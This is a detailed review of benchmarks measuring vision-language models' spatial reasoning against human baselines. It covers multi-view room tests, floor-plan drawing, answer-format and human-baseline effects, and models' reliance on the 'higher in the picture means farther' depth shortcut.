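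Some distortions remain even under a common protocol. Grok 4 scored −0.07 on SpatialViz, worse than guessing, because it sometimes reached the length limit while still reasoning, and the protocol counts a missing answer as wrong.

### Still pictures in 2026

More recent evidence comes from SpatialGen-Bench, a July 2026 test by Wang and colleagues. They selected its 470 questions, which cover 14 tasks, by hand from existing tests, including BLINK, VSR and MindCube. They removed unclear pictures and questions with more than one defensible answer. Some answers are labels or numbers, and others are a point, a region or a path on the picture.

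| Level | Examples of tasks | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | counting, depth, orientation, size | 74.6% | 97.4% |
| Understanding | relations, perspective, layout of a scene | 44.3% | 85.7% |
| Reasoning | chains of relations, whether something fits | 56.6% | 77.9% |
| Interaction | where to grasp, how to get there | 69.7% | 87.6% |
| Overall | | 61.04% | 87.79% |

Wang and colleagues arranged the levels from basic to advanced, but GPT-5.4 does worst on the second level. Models are weakest on perspective, where the best system still trails people by 51 points, compared with 31 on relations and 29 on working out a scene's layout from limited views. These figures are rough because each task has only about 35 questions, but o3 and GPT-5 were also weakest on perspective a year earlier.

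The 20 systems that answered in text included GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and several models trained for robots or spatial tasks. Cosmos3-Nano scored within a point of GPT-5.4.

Wang and colleagues also tested 11 systems that answer by drawing on the picture, for example by marking an object or shading a region. The best, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, scored 54.5% overall. It correctly answered 71 of the 192 questions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Some spatial answers may be easier to draw than to put into words, although any two models with different training would each correctly answer some questions the other missed. Of the wrong drawn answers, 88% were readable but spatially incorrect, so poor drawing was usually not the cause.

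### Several views of one room

A person who walks through a room can say where the door is relative to the window, even without seeing both at once. In *SpaceCast-Bench*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with 3,862 questions about 182 rooms. They calculated the correct answers from a three-dimensional scan of each room, and ten annotators checked that the questions were clear and answerable from the photographs.

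For 13 of the 16 question types, the first and last photographs each show some of the objects in the question, but no photograph shows all of them. Overlapping photographs in between, which Li and colleagues call bridge views, connect the first photograph to the last. The model has to combine the views into one layout before it can compare the objects.

About a third of the questions are about the room as it is. The others describe a change that the photographs don't show. In "local" questions, somebody moves one object, carries it around another, or takes it away, along with anything resting on it. In "global" questions, the whole arrangement turns by some angle. For 2,217 of these 2,494 questions, the change alters the answer, so a model that reports the relation in the photographs will be wrong.

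In an October 2026 study of 21 models, the best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%. People scored 87.2%, and random guessing gives 25.9%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.7%, Qwen3.7-Plus 55.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 38.3%, and GPT-5.4 37.7%. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 39.3%. Six models with special spatial training scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, about the same as guessing. The study did not include Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra, so the strongest models are probably less than 29 points behind people.

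Imagining a change does not always make a question harder. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 67% on questions about the room as it is, 45% after an imagined local change, and 69% after an imagined rotation of the whole room. A rotation affects every direction in the same way, so a model that has the layout can apply one rule to all of it, whereas moving a single object means updating some relations and keeping the rest.

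*SpaceCast-Bench* also separates questions about direction by reference frame. Li and colleagues give this split for six models, two from each group:

| Model | Camera's frame | Object's frame | World's frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 53.9% | 48.3% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.7% | 39.4% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.5% | 24.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.3% | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| SenseNova-SI-1.2 (spatial training) | 25.6% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
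| SpatialLadder (spatial training) | 22.6% | 23.5% | 31.6% |

The four general models do worst when they have to judge from an object's own front and sides. Qwen3-VL-4B scores 16.2%, well below chance, which suggests that it consistently follows a wrong rule. It could be answering from the camera's viewpoint when the question specifies the object's, although the scores alone cannot prove it. The questions state which viewpoint to use, so the ambiguity of "left" does not excuse these errors.

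In a further experiment, Li and colleagues removed the bridge views. Accuracy on the world's frame, averaged over the six models, fell from 39.9% to 34.6%, and the other two frames lost about two points each, so the models do make some use of these connecting photographs. When Li and colleagues instead added written three-dimensional data about the room, the two commercial models gained 30.7 points on average. Apparently, these models can do much of the reasoning once they have the layout, but mostly lack a reliable way to get it from photographs.

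### Photographs and videos in Humanity's Sixth Sense

A test from Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations, and its partner Elorian does include the strongest models of autumn 2026. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions, 288 on photographs and 234 on silent videos, about things people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and only 15% passed three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected a question if zooming in would make the answer obvious, if it needed expert knowledge, or if they disagreed about the answer.

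Models answer in free text. Claude Opus 5 marks each answer against a list of requirements, and the answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them. Two other models from different companies gave the same verdict on more than 95% of the answers.

Only one of the four subject areas, "physical and spatial logic", is spatial in the sense of the other tests in this section. The rest cover events over time, social situations and abstract patterns. The table gives some of the 25 models at their highest tested reasoning effort:

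| Model | Photographs | Videos | Physical and spatial (both) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.6% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.5% | 47.9% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.3% | 36.5% | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.2% | 34.8% | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.7% | 36.0% | 41.1% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 38.3% | 26.2% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| People | 94.1% | 91.9% | 94.9% | 93.1% |

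The best model scores 41 points below people in the spatial area, a slightly larger gap than in the test as a whole. Of the 25 models, 23 score lower on videos than on photographs, by 7.3 points on average, while people score only about two points lower. Part of the difference comes from how many frames of a video the model receives. GPT-6 Astra's score on videos rose by 17.9 points when Guo and colleagues gave it up to 500 frames instead of 10.

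Some of the progress on this test has been sudden. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6 Sol 31.2%, but GPT-6.1 Sol reached 46.6%. On Scale Labs' October 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon had moved into first place with 55.4%. Its margin of error is 4.2 points and GPT-6 Astra's is 4.1, so the two are level.

The leading models have very different strengths across the four parts of the spatial area. GPT-6 Astra got 22% on judging whether someone or something can reach a place, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 52% and Claude Opus 5.5 got 59%. All three scored between 38% and 44% on imagining the scene from another viewpoint. The parts average fewer than 50 questions each, so small differences mean nothing, but the 37-point gap on reachability is too large to be chance. More reasoning did not help GPT-6 Astra with reachability, where it scored 22% at both medium and maximum effort.

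Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. Misjudged size or fit accounts for 56% of the errors about what is reachable and 62% of those about whether an action is feasible. Another common error is assuming that two things that overlap in the picture are next to each other in space.

Giving the models tools barely reduced the second kind of error, confusing overlap with depth. Guo and colleagues put four models into programs that let them work in many steps and inspect parts of a picture again. On a subset of 388 questions, the best combination reached 59.3%. Total failures across the four models fell from 944 to 759, as the models caught details they had missed, but errors from confusing overlap with depth only fell from 102 to 101. Enlarging part of a photograph reveals small things but adds no information about how far away they are.

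### Floor plans: a tie with people

On one test, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had matched the human score of 0.586 as of late October 2026. A model receives about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and draws its floor plan, showing the rooms, their relative sizes and the doorways between them. It works through 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes from one to the next.

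The score mostly measures whether the right rooms connect. A program turns each plan into a graph, with rooms as points and doorways as lines, and compares it with the graph of the real apartment. Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity of the connections:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A is the set of connections in the real apartment and B the set in the drawing. If an apartment has five connections, and the drawing also has five, of which four are right, then four connections are in both sets and six are in at least one, so J = 4/6, or about 0.67. Another 20% of the score depends on how many doors each room has, and 10% each on the overall density of connections and the number of rooms. The number of doors and the orientation count for 5% each. Andon Labs then rescales the result so that a random plan gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

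| Model | Score (October 2026) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| People (12 apartments) | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |

The leaderboard doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. When Andon Labs released the test in May 2026, GPT-5.5 was among the top three, so the best score has risen by more than half in about five months.

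The tie is progress, because the model has to recognise the same doorway from two rooms and combine 20 photographs into one plan. But it is weak evidence that models have caught up on the abilities where they trail people in other tests. The scoring accepts a plan in any rotation and also in mirror image, so a model that consistently swaps left and right loses no points. None of the six components of the score measures room size. Knowledge of how apartments are usually arranged also helps, and Andon Labs reports that the best models use their notes to build up such knowledge. The human score is far from perfect and comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the exact tie is partly luck.

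Models also rank differently on the floor-plan test than on SpaceCast-Bench, although both use several views of indoor spaces. Gemini 3 Flash came second of 21 models on SpaceCast-Bench, but its floor plans were no better than random ones. GPT-5.4 scored 19 points lower than Gemini 3 Flash on SpaceCast-Bench, but scored 0.271 on the floor plans.

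## How do the human baseline and the answer format shape the gap?

With the same pictures and questions, the best model on SpatiaLab trails people by 33 points when it chooses from four options and by 24 points when it writes its own answer. The size of a gap depends on how testers ask the questions, how they mark the answers, and which people they compare the models with.

### Collecting a human baseline

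*HumanVQA* (2026), a study from the California Institute of Technology, audited the reports on 101 VQA benchmarks. About half of the reports included no human baseline, and very few described how people viewed the pictures.

SpatiaLab reports a human baseline but gives few details about it. In the appendix, Wasi and colleagues describe the volunteers who wrote the questions (engineering graduates aged 24 to 30) and their training, but include no section on who answered the questions for the human score. The introduction mentions only "human annotators", so they may already have known the test's categories well.

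The human baseline probably contains one answer to each question. The multiple-choice score of 87.57% is 1,226 right answers out of 1,400, and all six category scores also correspond to whole numbers of right answers in both formats. Averages over several people would almost always produce fractions. The answers could have come from one person, from several people who divided up the questions, or from a vote. If they came from one person, someone else might have scored quite differently.

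For *SITE*, seven people answered 300 questions, 50 from each of six categories, and their chance-corrected scores averaged 0.68. The abstract calls them experts, but the method section only calls them participants. Expertise would matter for tasks such as working out the matrix of numbers that describes a camera's movement, which is part of the three-dimensional information category. People scored 0.55 in that category and 0.53 on movement and navigation, which includes following a route through a long video, compared with 0.88 on combining several views.

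Testing people on a sample saves effort, but the sample can be harder or easier than the full test. GPT-4o scored about the same on SITE's 300-question sample (0.36) as on the full test (0.38), but on three-dimensional information it scored 0.11 on the sample and 0.27 on the full test. Comparing people's sample scores with GPT-4o's full-test scores would therefore make the model look too strong in that category. The same caution applies to GPT-5's near tie with people on SITE. On two extra tasks about matching and ordering views from different cameras, people scored between 0.96 and 1.00, and GPT-4o between 0.11 and 0.38 on the same questions.

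Other researchers choose their human participants differently. In *The BLA Benchmark* (2023), a test of basic language skills with pictures, three coauthors judged a random sample. For *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), ten graduate students each answered questions in areas they were good at, so the baseline is closer to skilled than to average performance. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reconstruction, has one of the better-documented baselines. Thirty adults answered the same 60 questions with no time limit. They could zoom in but not make sketches, and the researchers marked their answers by the same rules as the models'. The researchers note that this convenience sample shows whether people can understand the questions but does not estimate the ability of the population.

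The human baseline also depends on how long people see the picture. In the *HumanVQA* experiment, 153 people answered questions from ten benchmarks after seeing each picture for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked. Models such as CLIP, which process the picture and the text separately, tended to share mistakes with people who had only glimpsed the picture about as often as their accuracy alone would predict. The mistakes of VLMs that write their answers, especially the more accurate ones, were more like those of people with no time limit. So people with no time limit are the more natural comparison for current VLMs.

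Finally, researchers have to combine the answers. BLA used a majority vote, which can raise the score considerably. If three people are each right with probability p and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.80 this gives 0.90. But people often find the same questions hard, and then a vote helps much less. In *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine small visual cues into a whole, seven people who were not authors wrote free-text answers. They averaged 66.4%, and the majority was right on 80 of 120 questions (66.7%).

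### Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

People lose points when they make mistakes, but also when the answer key is wrong or a question has more than one good answer. A perfect model would lose points on those faulty questions too. On SpatiaLab's multiple-choice test, 174 human answers were marked wrong, and 67 of them were on depth and occlusion questions, which make up less than a fifth of the test. Either people find these questions unusually hard, or more of them have doubtful answers than in the rest of the test.

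Some of the examples that Wasi and colleagues print still have problems after three rounds of review. One question asks what is between a building and a street lamp. The correct option is "A monument of various statues", and one of the wrong options is "Statue". Another asks which of two named books is closer to a third. Its four options are the two books, a book that the question does not mention, and "nan", software's code for a missing value. Anyone who reads the question can rule out the last two options and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, but the chance correction assumes 25%.

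Answer keys written by a model need more checking. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), a model generated four kinds of question together with their answers. Human reviewers corrected about 12% of the answers for two of the kinds, 22% for a third, and 43% for the questions that depended most on the picture. If the reviewers miss an error, a model that reads the picture correctly is marked wrong, and one that makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the key is marked right.

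Human answers can also help correct an answer key. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) tested people and then updated the list of synonyms that count as correct. This makes later marking fairer, but it also fits the key to the wording of the people in the baseline, which gives them an advantage over a model that uses a different valid word.

### The same questions in two formats

SpatiaLab includes every question in both multiple-choice and free-text form. On multiple choice, after correcting for the 25% expected from guessing, the best model scores (0.5493 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40 and humans score (0.8757 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.83, so the model reaches 48% of the human level. In free text, where guessing rarely succeeds, the best model's raw accuracy is 14 points lower, but it reaches 40.93 / 64.93 = 63% of the human level.

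These figures come from two different models, though. The table follows individual models from one format to the other:

| | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, chance-corrected | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.57% | 0.83 | 64.93% |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.93% | 0.40 | 23.36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.29% | 0.39 | 40.93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.29% | 0.31 | 30.93% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 31.64% | 0.09 | 9.64% |

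Switching from multiple choice to free text narrows the gap with humans for GPT-5-mini, which rises from 47% to 63% of the human level. The same switch widens the gap for InternVL3.5-72B, which falls from 48% to 36%.

Wasi and colleagues found that models lose 23 points on average when the answer options are removed, and they warn that multiple choice overstates what models can do. Much of this loss comes from no longer being able to guess from the options. A model that knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on multiple choice and k in free text, so a model that knows none of the answers loses 25 points. The smallest model in the table loses 22 points, but its free-text score is almost exactly its multiple-choice score corrected for guessing. The free-text scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also match their corrected scores almost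 exactly.

InternVL3.5-72B does struggle with free text, losing 17 points even after the correction. Wasi and colleagues suspect that models like this one have trained mostly on choosing answers. The instructions also tell models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single number but to write two to four sentences in free text, which gives them more chances to say something false.

Some models can also answer by drawing on the picture, and for them the format can matter even more. Wang and colleagues tested SenseNova-Vision-7B in both formats on SpatialGen-Bench. It scored 33% in text and 83% in drawings on depth, but 74% in text and 11% in drawings on size. Even with so few questions per task, these differences are far too large to be chance. A model that scores low in one format may therefore still be able to use the relevant information in another.

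### Why people score only 65% in free text

Losing the chance to guess correctly explains only about 4 of the 23 points that people lose between the two formats. Something else must explain the other 18 or 19.

Strict marking is an obvious possible explanation. The marker, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was told to be "a strict evaluator". It received the question, the official answer and the model's answer, but not the picture, so it could not check whether a different answer was also true. For the picture with the monument, "a statue" is a reasonable answer, but the marker may reject it. Someone who saw the four options could tell that the question writer wanted the whole monument.

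The human score is probably low mainly because many questions don't make clear what kind of answer the writer wanted, rather than because of marking errors. When Wasi and colleagues checked the marker against three people, its agreement with their majority ranged from 71% on size and scale to 100% on 3D geometry. If marking errors were the main cause, people should lose the most points on size and the fewest on geometry, but they lose between 15 and 21 points in every category after the chance correction, including 18 on geometry. This check would not reveal unclear questions, because the three people also marked answers against the official key.

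A human score of 65% is therefore better evidence about the questions and the answer key than about people's spatial ability. The model's score, at 63% of the human level, is a fair estimate of the gap only if vague questions hurt models and people equally, and they may not. Models wrote several sentences, and a longer answer is more likely to contain the expected word. If people wrote only a word or two, the comparison favours the models.

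Low human scores in free text don't always mean that the answer key is bad. In *GestaltBench*, people averaged about the same as on SpatiaLab, but for 107 of the 120 questions (89%), at least one person gave the accepted answer. Three models that answered 60 of the questions under the same conditions as people scored between 18% and 30%, compared with 67% for people, so the format doesn't explain the gap there.

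### Option order and wording

A model that tends to choose option A gets extra points whenever A is correct. Circular evaluation, used in the general test MMBench, removes this advantage. The tester asks a four-option question four times, moving every option along one place each time, and gives credit only if the model is right all four times. A model that always answers A scores zero, and random guessing passes a question with probability (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. A model that reliably answers 40% of the questions correctly and guesses the rest at random would score 55% under ordinary marking and just over 40% under circular evaluation, which is close to what the chance correction gives.

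The order of the answer options does not always affect accuracy. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) swapped the two possible answers for six VLMs, and their accuracy stayed the same. Rewording the question had more effect. On one set of pictures, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76% to 78% and Gemini's fell from 95% to 91%. The questions were about recognising objects, and the models are now old, so the result mainly shows that testers have to measure such effects rather than assume them.

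The same model can get different scores on the same test. Wasi and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Flash at 48.3% in their main multiple-choice results, but it averaged 51.9% over three runs in their appendix. Those three runs differed by only about half a point, so some detail of the set-up probably changed between the two results. The 3.6-point difference is larger than many of those between neighbouring models in the ranking.

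In SpinBench, Zhang and colleagues systematically varied the wording of questions about two objects on a table. Some variants reverse the relation, so that "Which object is on the left?" becomes "Which object is on the right?" Others rephrase the question without changing its meaning, for example as "Is the mug on the left or right of the cube?" A model is consistent on a pair of questions if it gets both right or both wrong. GPT-5 was consistent on 97.1% of pairs and InternVL3-38B on 95.7%, but several small models were below 30%.

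*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test by Kelly and colleagues, uses questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Many tests report whether a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, but this one gives credit only if the model succeeds in all k attempts and also on close variants of the question. Kelly and colleagues want to know whether models fail easy questions because they lack an ability or because they don't use it reliably.

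Requiring a model to succeed on every attempt lowers even high scores. If a model is right with probability p and its attempts are independent, it succeeds in all k attempts with probability pᵏ, so a score of 97% would fall to 86% over five attempts (0.97⁵ = 0.86). But real attempts are not independent. When Wasi and colleagues ran SpatiaLab three times with the same questions, models mostly got the same ones right and wrong, with correlations of about 0.95 or higher. Testing variants of a question is therefore likely to reveal more than repeating it unchanged.

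### Does inconsistency show a lack of understanding?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model lacks genuine spatial understanding if it does not treat "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" as the same fact. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.89 between accuracy and consistency across models.

Part of that correlation between accuracy and consistency follows from arithmetic. If a model has accuracy p and its errors are unrelated, it would be consistent on a fraction p² + (1 − p)² of pairs. GPT-5 answered about 98% of SpinBench's two-object questions correctly, so the formula predicts a consistency of 96%, and its actual consistency is 97.1%. For a model this accurate, measuring consistency adds little information beyond accuracy.

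People are inconsistent too. The human participants in SpinBench correctly answered every question about which object was in front or behind, but only about 81% of those about which was nearer or farther, although the two relations mean almost the same thing from the camera's position. If their errors on near and far questions were unrelated, they would be consistent on only 69% of pairs, well below GPT-5. They presumably understand the word "near", but they may have misread the question, or the objects may have been at similar distances. Zhang and colleagues' consistency ranking includes no human figure for comparison.

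The argument is much stronger for the least consistent models. Random guessing on two-option questions would give 50% consistency, but SpaceThinker-3B, a model with special spatial training, scored 11.1%. Occasional lapses cannot push a model that far below chance. A model that always picked the first option, whatever the picture showed, would fall that far below because it would get one question right and the other wrong whenever the relation was reversed.

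High consistency does not prove understanding either. In another SpinBench task, models and people see a person's face before and after a turn and say which way the person turned. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 97% of the time when left and right were defined from the viewer's perspective, but about 17% of the time when they were defined from the person's own. It seems to have used the viewer's perspective for almost every turn, whichever one the question specified. People did better from the person's own perspective (about 81% correct) than from the viewer's (63%).

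## Can a model answer from the usual layout of photographs?

In most photographs, things near the bottom of the frame are closer to the camera than things further up. A model that has learned this can answer many questions about depth without working out any distances. This is a layout shortcut, a regularity of ordinary photographs that gives the right answer without spatial reasoning. Unlike a language prior, it works only if the model uses the picture.

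The regularity comes from geometry. Suppose a camera points straight ahead from a height H above a flat floor, and its focal length is f pixels. A point on the floor at distance Z then appears this many pixels below the horizon:

fH / Z

With a camera height H of 1.5 metres and a focal length f of 1,000 pixels, a point on the ground 2 metres away is 750 pixels below the horizon and one 6 metres away is 250 pixels below it, so the farther point is higher in the picture. This rule can fail when objects stand on different surfaces. For example, a nearby book on a high shelf can appear above objects that are farther away. The rule reverses for lamps on a ceiling, where the farther ones appear lower.

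Older vision programs used the same cue. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) tests MonoDepth, a program that estimates distances from one picture. When the researchers changed an object's size in the picture but not the point where it touched the ground, the program did not change its estimate of the object's distance.

### Sorting questions by whether the shortcut works

In *Why Far Looks Up*, a team from Seoul National University, Ohio State University and NVIDIA tested whether VLMs use this shortcut. They took depth questions from two existing tests: EmbSpatial-Bench, which Du, Wu and colleagues (2024) built from scanned and simulated indoor scenes, and the 3D part of CV-Bench, where the model must pick which of two marked objects is closer to the camera.

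The team compared the vertical centres of two objects in each question. A question is "consistent" if the farther object is higher in the picture, "counter" if it is lower, and "ambiguous" if the centres differ by less than 5% of the picture's height.

| | EmbSpatial-Bench | CV-Bench 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 976 (80.9%) | 363 (60.5%) |
| Counter | 129 (10.7%) | 65 (10.8%) |
| Ambiguous | 101 (8.4%) | 172 (28.7%) |

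A model that always answers that the higher object is farther, and guesses when the two are about level, would get all 363 consistent questions on CV-Bench right, half of the 172 ambiguous ones, and none of the 65 counter ones. Its score would be 449 out of 600, or 74.8%. The same calculation gives 85.1% on EmbSpatial-Bench, but this is probably too high, because those questions have four options and ask for the closest or farthest object, and the highest of several objects is not always the farthest.

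The failure is even harder to see in the overall score on EmbSpatial-Bench, because only a third of its 3,640 questions are about depth. The 129 counter questions make up 3.5% of the test, so a model could get them all wrong and still score 96.5%. In 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 90%, but they could still have been using the shortcut.

### Accuracy with and against the shortcut

The team tested three small open models, then trained each further on 80,000 to 2 million spatial examples from five existing datasets. They also tested RoboRefer-2B and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B. RoboRefer-2B is a model for robots that shares its base with NVILA-Lite-2B but was trained on over 20 million examples, some with depth maps. Random guessing would score 25% on EmbSpatial-Bench's depth questions and 50% on CV-Bench's.

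| Model | Extra spatial examples | EmbSpatial, consistent | EmbSpatial, counter | CV-Bench, consistent | CV-Bench, counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | none | 63.5% | 34.9% | 93.1% | 75.4% |
| | 400,000 | 62.7% | 27.1% | 89.5% | 56.9% |
| | 2 million | 65.3% | 39.5% | 90.6% | 72.3% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | none | 49.0% | 27.1% | 74.4% | 40.0% |
| | 400,000 | 61.1% | 34.1% | 81.3% | 58.5% |
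| | 2 million | 60.7% | 41.1% | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | none | 54.7% | 32.6% | 75.5% | 55.4% |
| | 400,000 | 52.6% | 27.1% | 65.8% | 58.5% |
| | 2 million | 60.9% | 24.0% | 62.0% | 53.8% |
| RoboRefer-2B | over 20 million | 87.0% | 59.7% | 98.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | none | 73.3% | 41.7% | 98.1% | 90.8% |

Every model does better on the consistent questions, but none follows the rule every time, since none gets all the counter questions wrong. NVILA came closest after 80,000 examples, scoring 15.5% on EmbSpatial-Bench's counter questions (95% confidence interval about 10% to 23%). A model that merely found these questions hard would score around 25%.

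More spatial training widens the gap in some cases and narrows it in others, although the team concludes that the bias grows with more data. On EmbSpatial-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL's gap widened from 22 to 37 points, but the other two models' gaps were slightly smaller after 2 million examples than at the start. On CV-Bench, NVILA's gap almost disappeared, falling from 34 points to 3.

Counter photographs may also be harder for other reasons, such as clutter or half-hidden objects. To rule this out, the team rendered a square corridor called SpatialTunnel with two objects in it. They moved each object through 16 positions around the floor, walls and ceiling, which changed its height in the picture but not its distance from the camera.

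Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 was right 67.3% of the time when the farther object was higher and 55.2% when it was lower. With reasoning, those figures rose to 98.0% and 92.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show this bias, scoring 90.5% and 93.3%.

Apparent size can mislead models in the same way. In another version of the corridor, the team enlarged the farther object and shrank the nearer one. The average probability that the most heavily trained Molmo gave to the right answer fell from 0.89 to 0.64.

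### Height and distance inside the models

The team also looked for the link between height and distance in the models' internal vectors. They asked two questions about each picture that differed only in the order of the objects, such as "Is the cup to the left or right of the laptop?" and "Is the laptop to the left or right of the cup?" For each question, they took the vector at the last token from one of the backbone's later layers, then subtracted one question's vector from the other's. The difference shows how the model's internal state changes when the relation flips.

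They then averaged these differences for "above", "below", "far" and "close" and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Their index of entanglement is

¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

The index is 0 if the model encodes height and distance independently. It was between 0.28 and 0.61 in all the small models, while left and right had almost no connection with height or distance.

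Distance was also the least stable of the three directions. In NVILA after training on 2 million examples, the differences had an average similarity of 0.55 for height but 0.10 for distance. Models with a more stable distance direction in the corridor pictures did better on the counter photographs (rank correlations of 0.76 for EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.80 for CV-Bench). This is good evidence that the measure captures something general, although many of the models are versions of the same three.

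The entanglement index is weaker evidence. RoboRefer has a higher index than the original Molmo (0.36 against 0.28) but does far better on counter questions. The team also computed the index on photographs from EmbSpatial-Bench, where the higher object is usually the farther one, so a model that correctly registered both height and distance could also show some entanglement.

### Stronger models on the same photographs

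*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested newer models on CV-Bench at low reasoning effort. It compared the bottom edges of the objects' boxes instead of their centres, which reflects the geometry better because an object usually meets the floor at its bottom edge. By this measure, the lower object is closer to the camera in 85.3% of the 600 photographs, so a model could get that score on the depth task by always choosing the lower object.

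Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98.2% on the depth task, Gemini 3.6 Flash 95.7% and GPT-5.5 95.0%. On the 88 photographs where the rule fails, they scored about 90%, 77% and 80%, estimated from the gaps that Dan reports. The models clearly use other evidence about depth too, but most of their errors are on those 88 photographs. They can also ignore height when it is easy to see what the objects stand on. In rendered scenes with some objects on pedestals, each model correctly answered at least 15 of the 16 questions where height was misleading.

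CV-Bench also asks which of two objects is nearer to a third. Comparing distances within the picture gives the right answer 80.2% of the time. On the 119 photographs where this shortcut fails, GPT-5.5 was right only 52% of the time.

Smaller open models still make many errors on depth. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) tested models on indoor photographs with distances measured by a depth sensor. When the closer object was lower and larger in the photograph, Gemma-4-12B scored 85.2% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.2%. When the closer object was higher and similar in size, Gemma's score fell to 39.6% and Qwen's to 75.0%.

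One result is evidence against a simple shortcut, such as the rule that objects higher in a picture are farther away. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2026) used pictures of five similar objects, one of them at a different distance, and controlled which depth cues were present. When height was the only cue, this rule would have given the right answer nearly every time. The 12 VLMs averaged 54%, where guessing gives 50%, while a program built to estimate depth got 99%. Most of these VLMs are old or small, and the set-up is unusual, but they evidently had not learned a rule that they could apply to any picture.

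### 3DSRBench: mirrored pictures and unusual viewpoints

Test makers can also try to remove shortcuts from the start. For *3DSRBench*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,100 questions about everyday photographs and 672 about rendered rooms. They avoided questions that an obvious shortcut would answer, and paired photographs so that the same question has opposite answers in each pair. They also mirrored each photograph from left to right. Mirroring doesn't change answers about depth but reverses answers about left and right, so a model gains nothing from knowing that most people hold tools in their right hand.

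Ma and colleagues use circular evaluation, which gives a model credit for a question only if it answers correctly under every order of the options. The last row of the table shows the result for a guesser that picks one answer at random and sticks with it when the order changes.

| | Height | Location | Orientation | Several objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
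| SpatialReasoner (spatial training) | 52.5% | 75.2% | 55.2% | 51.8% | 60.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 45.1% | 70.7% | 37.7% | 44.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7% | 68.9% | 32.2% | 41.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.2% | 59.6% | 21.6% | 39.0% | 44.2% |
| Consistent guesser | 50.0% | 50.0% | 41.7% | 45.0% | 45.8% |

The height questions are about which object is higher in the real scene, and judging this from a photograph depends on whether the camera points up or down. All four models score about as well as the guesser on them. Some of the low scores come from models that change their answer when the options are reordered, which the guesser never does. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table gives little evidence about current ones.

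For the rendered rooms, Ma and colleagues asked the same question about two views, one from a level camera at head height and the other from a camera that was tilted, near the floor or high up. All ten models did worse on the unusual view. GPT-4o fell from 51.2% to 44.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 59.9% to 49.5%. (The paper gives Gemini's relative loss as 32.2%, but these two scores make it 17.4%.) An unusual viewpoint changes the usual layout, but it also makes the whole picture unfamiliar, so either or both could explain the lower scores.

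### When is it a mistake to use the cue?

People also use height as a cue, which is reasonable if the cue is right 85% of the time. In *Up is best*, Anstis and Cavanagh (2023) showed people rows of ambiguous spikes, and people saw the spikes as pointing up about 70% of the time. Anstis and Cavanagh attribute this to a preference for seeing depth recede from the bottom of the view to the top. *Natural scene statistics predict how humans pool information across space* cites a series of studies that link human vision to the regularities of natural scenes.

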